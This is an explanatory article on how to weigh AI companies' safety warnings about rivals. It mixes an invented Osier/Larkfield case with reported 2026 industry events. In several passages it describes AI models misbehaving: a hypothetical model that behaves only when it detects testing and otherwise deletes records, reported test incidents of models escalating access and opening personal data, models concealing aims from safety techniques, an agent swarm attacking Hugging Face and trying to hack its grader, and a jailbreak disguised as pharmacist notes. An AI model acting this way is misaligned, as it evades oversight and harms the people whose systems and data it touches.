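# Credibility of safety warnings issued by a commercial competitor

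## What is a competitor's safety warning, and why would anyone doubt it?

A competitor's safety warning is a statement that a product is dangerous, made by a company that sells products in the same industry. Such warnings are common in artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that know most about the dangers of the newest systems also compete to sell them. A rival that hears one has to judge, sometimes within days, whether it is a finding or a competitive move.

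In an invented example, a company called Osier plans to release a new AI model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) in nine days. Osier's safety lead, who has to approve the release, reads a two-page notice from a rival, Larkfield, reporting alarming behaviour in Larkfield's own newest model. According to the notice, the model followed its instructions whenever its surroundings looked like a test, but when they looked real it sometimes deleted records it had orders to keep. Larkfield blames a common training method, which Osier also uses, and advises every company that uses it to delay its next release until it has checked for the same behaviour.

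Larkfield knows how many tests it ran, what it counted as a deletion, and whether the behaviour turned up in one run out of five or one out of five thousand. The lead knows none of this and cannot test Larkfield's model to find out. Larkfield is also releasing a competing product next month. If Osier waits six weeks, some of its prospective customers will sign with Larkfield, and the sales director will point this out when the lead asks for a delay. People in that meeting can hesitate without thinking Larkfield is lying, because Larkfield knows things Osier cannot see and profits if Osier believes the warning.

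### The companies

Larkfield and Osier have few real counterparts. These companies build frontier models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start it in early 2021, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), and runs it with Daniela Amodei, its president. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and is a close rival of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Amazon, the retailer and cloud-computing company, also build their own models. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and is now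 a division of his rocket company, SpaceX.

Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its suppliers or investors. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI and also supplies it with computing power, reportedly for about $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI's *Industry & Platforms*. By the same account, Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two largest backers, with Google reportedly holding roughly 14 percent of the company and Amazon having committed billions of dollars. If an Anthropic warning scared customers away from Gemini, Google would lose sales as a rival but might recover a little as a shareholder.

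These companies have a limited view of each other's newest systems, especially before release. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their companies' most capable internal models. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A safety lead at Meta who reads this cannot run the models, and so has to decide whether to trust the people who are worried about them. EconoTimes reports in *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* that Shaya Zarkesh, the researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that Anthropic's safety example may have little effect on rival labs without trust.

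### Three kinds of warning

The *warner* is the company that issues a warning, and the *recipient* is the rival that must decide how to respond. How much the recipient should worry about the warner's motives depends a good deal on whose product the warning is about.

Larkfield's notice is an *own-model warning*, in which a company reports a danger in its own system that rivals' systems may share. Such a warning tends to hurt the company's sales. A hospital choosing a supplier will read that Larkfield's model deletes records, and Osier's salespeople will point it out. Anthropic's prospectus gives some indication of how easily buyers are put off. It lists the risk that customers will delay or forgo purchases because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, although that dispute concerned permitted military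 uses and not a flaw in a model. An own-model warning can also help the company by making it look careful or its model look powerful.

Anthropic warned about its own models on September 9, 2026, when it published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity testing. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes unauthorized activity against real systems during exercises that should have run in isolation. In one incident, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. A rival might reasonably trust Anthropic's account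 of these embarrassing facts more than its reassuring interpretation of them.

A *rival-model warning* concerns a flaw in somebody else's product or safety practice. Suppose Larkfield's researchers discover a jailbreak for Osier's model, which is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The jailbreak disguises a request for poison recipes as a pharmacist's case notes. Larkfield publishes the discovery the same week both companies are bidding for a hospital contract. The warning does Larkfield no harm and may win it the contract, so its motives look worse here than they did in the case of the deleted records. But Osier can check this warning much more easily, because the model is its own. The lead can type in the case notes and know within the hour whether the jailbreak works.

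In the third kind, an *industry-wide warning*, a company says that all developers face a danger, and it often calls for rules or a slower pace. Larkfield's chief executive might tell a parliamentary committee that any sufficiently capable model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and ask for a law requiring every new model to pass an outside audit. Larkfield would have to obey the law too, but the rule could be a much greater obstacle to a small recipient of the warning. If an audit cost $20 million, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales and 10 percent for one with $200 million. The heads of several AI companies met similar suspicion about their motives when they called for a slower pace in September 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) opened with the question of what they had to gain.

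Some warnings are private. In 2023, AI companies pledged to the White House to work toward sharing information on "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores a company as meeting the part of this pledge that concerns other companies only if it tells them more than it has told the public.

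The formal channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three things:

- weaknesses in models, jailbreaks among them;
- threats from people trying to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them;
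- "capabilities of concern", such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

The Forum's *Progress Update* records that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks by February 2026. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not on the list, so it probably depends more than the members do on what its rivals say in public.

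A private warning brings the company that issues it no publicity or favourable law, which removes some of the usual reasons for suspicion but not all of them. If Larkfield had sent its notice only to Osier, Larkfield would still have gained just as much from a six-week delay.

### Sincerity, truth and remedy

People arguing about a rival's warning tend to confuse three separate questions: whether the rival is sincere, whether the warning is true, and whether the proposed remedy is right.

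A warning is sincere if the warner believes it, but this test is hard to apply to a company because its people may believe different things. The researcher who found the deleted records may be badly frightened, while the executive who chose the publication date had Osier's launch in mind. Such splits do occur. The employees in the Axios report also accused management of putting the race to win above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

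Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, is a useful test of how much one can infer from a company's words. By Nolan's count, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, and they include the statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. According to Nolan, the company also told investors that its models are now better at getting around certain safety techniques, sometimes by hiding their aims or behaviour, which is similar to what Larkfield describes.

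The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are probably mostly sincere. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and misleading investors is against the law. But every company that goes public has to list its risks, and lawyers have good reason to list too many. Saying that something "could" happen also commits the company to very little. The prospectus is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic takes these dangers seriously, but poor evidence of how likely they are.

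A sincere warning can still be mistaken. Larkfield's team may have left a label in its test files that let the model identify which runs were tests, so that the frightening pattern came from the test and would never appear in ordinary use. Or Larkfield's management may have rushed the notice out purely to spoil Osier's launch, and Osier's model may delete records anyway. A warner's potential gain is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but the danger may still be real. Osier needs to know both whether the behaviour is real in Larkfield's model and whether it also occurs in its own.

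Osier is not a neutral judge of the warning, because it wants to launch in nine days and would find it convenient to dismiss the warning as self-interested. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a risk that competitive pressure will drive the leading labs, deliberately or not, into a race to the bottom in which development outpaces safeguards. It cites the concern in OpenAI's own charter about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". This pressure gives the company issuing a warning a motive to exaggerate, but it also gives the recipient a motive to ignore the warning.

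People can also doubt the remedy a warning proposes. Even if Larkfield is sincere and right about the deleted records, it does not follow that Osier should wait six weeks. Osier might do better to launch on time and deny the model permission to delete anything, or it might need to scrap the model and train another. People who agree on a danger often disagree about the remedy. Nordqvist observes that researchers who accept that more capable AI carries risks still differ on whether to keep building it, depending on the benefits they expect, their confidence in safeguards, and whether they think slowing one laboratory would slow the industry.

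A company can believe its own warnings and still keep building, despite the popular argument that a sincere company would stop. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending the development of frontier AI, on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. An insincere company could also keep building, so a rival can learn less from a company's failure to stop than that company's defenders or critics suppose.

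The lead at Osier cannot know what people at Larkfield are thinking, but four things could make the warning more credible, and their absence could make it less so. They help the lead judge whether the warning is sincere and whether it is true. A six-week delay would still need a separate justification.

- **Cost:** if Larkfield has postponed its own product because of the deleted records, it has done something that would make little commercial sense unless it believed the warning.
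- **Reproducible evidence:** if Larkfield publishes its test in enough detail for others to run it, Osier can look for the behaviour in its own model and no longer has to take Larkfield's word.
- **Third-party confirmation:** a body that neither issued the warning nor competes with the companies it affects can check the finding, perhaps with access to Larkfield's model that Larkfield would never grant a rival.
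- **Track record:** if Larkfield has raised alarms before, the lead can ask how many of them turned out to be right.

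## Do AI companies discount each other's warnings?

AI companies often discount each other's warnings in public, though not consistently. AI executives have called a rival's warning a marketing device or a bid for favourable regulation, and some have endorsed other warnings within a day of doing so. Examples of companies changing their conduct are harder to find, and it is harder still to show that a rival's warning caused the change.

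### Dismissals

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Chris Murphy, a US senator, responded with an urgent call for AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Murphy on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He added that these people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Meta was then publishing such models, which can be downloaded freely. LeCun's post did not mention any specific error in Anthropic's report.

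Sam Altman made a milder accusation in 2026. He reportedly said that Anthropic used fear to market Mythos, a model it had presented as exceptionally good at hacking. Altman could believe this without doubting that Mythos could do what Anthropic said, because a company can also use fear to sell a model whose dangers are real.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei said, and accused Amodei of claiming that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this.

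According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Huang argued on July 24 that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Huang's letter was not a reply to Amodei, but the two men wanted different policies, and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that Amodei wanted controlled more tightly.

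### The criticism of xAI

Employees have also criticised rivals, sometimes more specifically than their bosses. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety testing, although its main competitors customarily published such reports for their own models. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said that they at least did some testing and documented it.

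This was a rival-model warning, but nobody had to trust Barak or Marks, because anyone could look for the missing report.

On August 20, 2025, about five weeks later, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 (a document describing the model and its tests) and a finished framework for managing risk. The criticism may have hurried xAI along, but nobody can say by how much without an account from inside the company. xAI also had other reasons to publish. It had promised such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, released a draft in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In July, Grok had caused a scandal by posting antisemitic messages. On July 31, xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the EU's rules for those models took effect on August 2.

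### The essay of September 2026

The largest test so far began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was an accident at a competitor, OpenAI. A swarm of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

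Amodei's industry-wide warning drew on a rival's accident, so it could easily have looked like an attack on the rival. Amodei tried to prevent this by writing that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the accident had been its own.

The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
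2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they are safe, not halting training or technical progress.

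According to the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Their endorsements committed the companies to very little. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Elon Musk as replying that Amodei was "right", a reply that made no commitment for xAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed an idea close to one he had already published. Only Altman added commitments that outsiders could later check. He promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI and that safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing.

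Most of these rivals had already said similar things in July, so one also can't infer that Amodei changed their minds. On July 14 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared.

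Altman had a more direct reason to believe Amodei, because the accident involved OpenAI's own model. Semafor reports that in July he called an escape and hack by a rogue agent the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. OpenAI had already seen the danger in its own system and did not need to rely on a rival's word, so the quick agreement in September is weak evidence of how these companies treat a warning they cannot check for themselves.

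Nvidia and Meta, whose objections were already public, stayed outside the agreement. Huang had argued for open models, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in the Wall Street Journal in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Zuckerberg also said he was surprised by how much of the discussion was "filled with doom".

The Chinese government was more hostile. TechRadar reports that Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said such behaviour would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so a Chinese developer would have reason to wonder whether the proposal was meant to make AI safer or to keep China behind. President Trump also rejected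 a slowdown, saying that it would let China catch up.

### What the endorsers had done by December

On September 29, seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

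The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Meta and Nvidia. Meta and Nvidia had not joined the others in endorsing Amodei's essay, but they made the same promises to the government. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* on December 6 that the six would hire outside auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. For Google and xAI, the accord is the main new commitment on record since their leaders agreed with Amodei. It is hard to attribute to the essay, because Meta and Nvidia signed as well.

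Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff.

OpenAI is the best test of whether an endorsement led to action, since Altman had promised something specific. On November 16 it announced a first phase of embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these cover the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Some of this access goes well beyond what a customer or an outside tester would normally get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can look for misbehaviour in the company's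 largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within that run.

Outside assessors at OpenAI still have less access than employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier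 AI*, published nine days after Altman's promise, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme, also concludes that it falls short of the pledge. The White House accord was easier to satisfy than Altman's September 12 promise, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the promise.

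OpenAI did change its conduct, but by less than Altman had said it would. The cause could have been Amodei's warning, the damage from OpenAI's own accident, pressure from the White House, or Anthropic's example. OpenAI could have followed Anthropic's example in order to hire good researchers, even if it thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Amodei writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

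### Is agreement among competitors evidence of danger?

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, employees of the rival companies issued a joint warning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on July 28, had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). It warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control once AI can automate AI research, a point the leading companies think could be close. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

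The list included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies.

Critics of the statement complained of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and asked why an industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, said all of these criticisms had merit, but welcomed the debate as a sign that people were paying attention. The statement cites competitive pressure as the reason the industry doesn't stop on its own, a predicament that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described two days later.

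The leading AI companies might all gain from a slower pace that bound everyone, because it would tend to preserve the existing order. Amodei himself presents coordination as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Agreement between these companies may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between competitors who have reasons to contradict one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Those facts are a reason to doubt whether Amodei should set the pace, but they don't show whether the pace is dangerous.

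How much the signatures add also depends on where the signatories got their information. Suppose three other companies endorse Larkfield's notice about deleted records after only reading it. The lead at Osier then has four companies' names but the results of only one test. The signatories in 2026 had more independent evidence than that. Several companies had seen incidents of their own, and people at each company could see how much of their own research AI was taking over. But the signatories had also all read about Hugging Face and had been reading one another's essays all summer, so 1,200 signatures are worth far less than 1,200 independent observations.

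The most informative signatures are probably those of people whose employers opposed the statement. Zhao and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, both signed although Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for pacing. If the statement were merely a plan by the leading companies to protect their position, it would be odd for senior researchers at a company that opposed it to sign. Still, signing committed them to little, since the statement asked for the means to slow down later and didn't require anyone to do so now.

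On balance, the agreement is good evidence that many well-informed people at competing companies are worried about automated AI research. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because some of them share interests and most rely on the same sources. It hardly supports any particular rule or speed limit, since the statement proposes neither.

### The recipient's motive to disbelieve

Accusations of self-interest usually come from the company that hears a warning and target the company that issued it, but the accusers have interests too. LeCun worked for a company that published open models when he accused Anthropic of trying to regulate them out of existence. Huang sells chips, and a slower industry would presumably buy fewer of them. Altman criticised the marketing of a product that competed with his own. These interests don't make them wrong, but a company that considers a competitor's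 motives when judging its warning should also consider its own.

Investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay, and Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the market's reaction strongly discourages companies from slowing down, even those that sincerely want to.

The costs also arrive at different times. If a six-week delay would cost Osier $30 million, acting on Larkfield's warning means losing that money this quarter. Ignoring the warning costs nothing unless the model later deletes a customer's records, and the customer may then bear part of the loss. People at Osier can find disbelief more persuasive without being cynical, by accepting the first plausible reason not to delay. They can always say that Larkfield wants to slow them down, and they may even be right. But since Osier would be tempted to say this whether or not the danger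 was real, an outsider should learn very little from hearing it.

Self-interest can also make a company too quick to agree with a competitor's warning. Amodei's essay treated the Hugging Face attack as a problem for the whole industry, which was a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than "OpenAI lost control of its agents". Altman may have believed the whole essay and also welcomed that explanation.

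A company's dismissal of a warning deserves more weight if the company has first looked for the danger. If Osier runs the test on its own model and finds nothing, that result is an equally good reason to launch whoever sent the notice. Before running the test, the lead could remove Larkfield's name from the notice and ask two engineers who do not work on the launch to judge the evidence. They might well guess the author because the industry has so few companies, but they would still have to start with the deleted records.

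## What could a company gain by exaggerating a danger?

A company that exaggerates a danger might slow down a rival, win a rule that hurts competitors more than itself, look more responsible than them, or advertise how powerful its product is. Each motive would lead the company to behave a little differently, so one can compare those behaviors with what AI companies have done.

### Slowing a rival

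Osier plans to launch in nine days and Larkfield in about 30. If both delay by six weeks, as Larkfield's notice advises, Osier launches on day 51 and Larkfield on about day 72, so Osier is still first. But if Larkfield has already finished its own checks and launches on schedule, it beats Osier by about three weeks. Osier's safety lead could learn a lot by asking Larkfield for its new release date.

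An industry-wide pause benefits the company with the best product on the market, because its customers have nothing better to switch to. A company in third place would rather have a limit that stops only the leaders, such as a cap on the largest training runs, so that it can catch up. If companies exaggerated dangers to gain this kind of advantage, they would call for a general pause when ahead and resist one when behind.

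Anthropic's timing fits that pattern. Investors valued the company above OpenAI for the first time in May 2026, it proposed a worldwide system for suspending development in June, and Amodei published his essay on pacing in September. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating like this.

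The accidents and faster progress that Amodei gave as his reasons happened in the same months, so a sincere company might also have spoken up then. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain. It had just lost its lead in valuation and could be expected to object to a slower pace, yet Altman endorsed the essay within a day. ABC News reports that OpenAI representatives also told reporters they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

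Leading AI companies could all save money if their warnings led them to slow down together. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, argues that slowing down is in the financial interest of Anthropic and OpenAI, though it would hurt their suppliers and the financiers who profit from the building boom. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year training new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. A company that stopped alone would lose customers, but if both stopped, each would keep its customers and save $10 billion a year.

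That arrangement would closely resemble a cartel, and competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. In his essay, Amodei asked for government help where the law hinders coordination. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although it proposes its own way of structuring safety talks.

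Companies that mainly wanted to save money together would need an agreement to spend less, and would have little use for outside evaluators with continuing access to their systems. Anthropic committed to such evaluators first. On November 30 it also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did so without waiting for its rivals, and stopping alone doesn't slow them down.

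### Regulatory advantage

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known version of this accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Axios's *New AI battle* quotes Sacks's reply: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

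The White House and Anthropic were already fighting over state AI laws. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed a major AI bill in California. Axios also asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests.

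Economists have a standard explanation for how a company could profit from regulation that it has to obey itself. In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors enough. Competitors with higher costs charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its own price. If it sells *q* units, its price rises by Δp and its cost per unit rises by Δc, its profit changes by roughly *q* × (Δp − Δc), so it gains when its price rises by more than its cost. The company doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

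A fixed cost helps a large company mainly by driving small competitors out or keeping them from starting. If the $20 million audit in Larkfield's proposed law came due every year, it would take 20 percent of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales, possibly more than its whole profit, but only 0.2 percent for a company with $10 billion. If the small company closes and a quarter of its customers move to the large one, the large company gains $25 million in sales. At a profit margin of 30 percent, that adds $7.5 million in profit, less than the $20 million it spent on its own audit. Three such companies would have to close before the large company's extra profit exceeded the cost of the audit.

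So a large company has little to gain from such a law unless it faces many small competitors or expects one of them to grow. The law would also not hurt Anthropic's strongest rivals, OpenAI and Google, because they can afford $20 million as easily as Anthropic can.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why sincere and self-interested people often support the same rule. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. We can't judge whether the Baptists were right about drinking from the fact that bootleggers profited from the ban.

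A single AI company can contain both Baptists, who sincerely want regulation, and bootleggers, who would profit from it. A researcher may want mandatory testing because the test results are frightening, while the finance director notices that two start-ups could not pay for it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of experience judging corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even if that's right, it only shows that some people at Anthropic are sincere, and others there could still favour regulation for commercial reasons.

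#### What would capture look like?

Regulatory capture often refers to a company taking control of the people who enforce a law, which is narrower than asking for a convenient law. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) describes a company doing this when it cannot repeal the law. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American regulator that airlines influenced so thoroughly that it approved no new major airline in 40 years. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word for AI, because big business is the "father of the regulations" and has no need to capture them.

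A company that wanted regulation to hurt its competitors would presumably ask for rules with high fixed costs and few exemptions. Amodei has said Anthropic does the opposite. In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast, and Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn, Amodei pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models.

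California's law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If the hypothetical audit law had a similar exemption, the company earning $100 million would pay nothing and the company earning $10 billion would still pay $20 million, which would remove most of the large company's advantage. A mid-sized challenger earning $600 million would still have to pay 3.3 percent of its revenue, so it might have a legitimate complaint.

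Exemptions based on revenue also don't settle the argument about open models. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A rule requiring every developer to be able to shut down its most capable models would be easy for Anthropic to satisfy and perhaps impossible for a company that publishes its models, whatever its revenue. Amodei told his critics that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, though whether a proposal does so depends on its text.

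Sacks predicted that an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers, would make models wait in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn answered that regulated industries can still be competitive, and gave the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably find compliance easier. The example shows that safety rules need not end competition, but it is weak evidence about AI because a restaurant is much cheaper to start than a frontier AI company.

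#### Political costs

Anthropic's warnings were an unlikely way to win favours from Washington. Axios judged in October 2025 that the company's regulatory efforts would not help it in Trump's Washington, and noted that Amodei had been absent from White House technology events while rivals such as OpenAI attended. But a company can misjudge its politics, or hope that the next government will be friendlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) carries part of an Associated Press analysis in which Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, suggests that the calls for caution were partly aimed at the midterm elections, after which the political climate might change.

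The leading companies have also supported opposite sides in an election. In June 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's backers had spent $7.6 million to defeat a state legislator and that Anthropic had spent $10 million to support him. The two companies would have had little reason to oppose each other if they were promoting fear of AI together to bring in rules that protected them both.

OpenAI's record on regulation is inconsistent. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. This fits better with a company that likes to be seen asking for regulation, but objects when a particular rule would hurt it, than with a plan to burden competitors with strict rules.

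The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that regulatory capture doesn't explain a call to pause. The established airlines, for example, kept flying while their regulator kept newcomers out, and they would have gained little from a pause that grounded them too. The argument is weaker against Amodei's proposal, because "pacing" would let companies keep training and selling models, and Dayen may be right that the leaders would save money by going more slowly.

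### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill is a better test than any speech of whether the company wants regulation in order to disadvantage its competitors, because a company with that aim would have to write provisions that achieve it.

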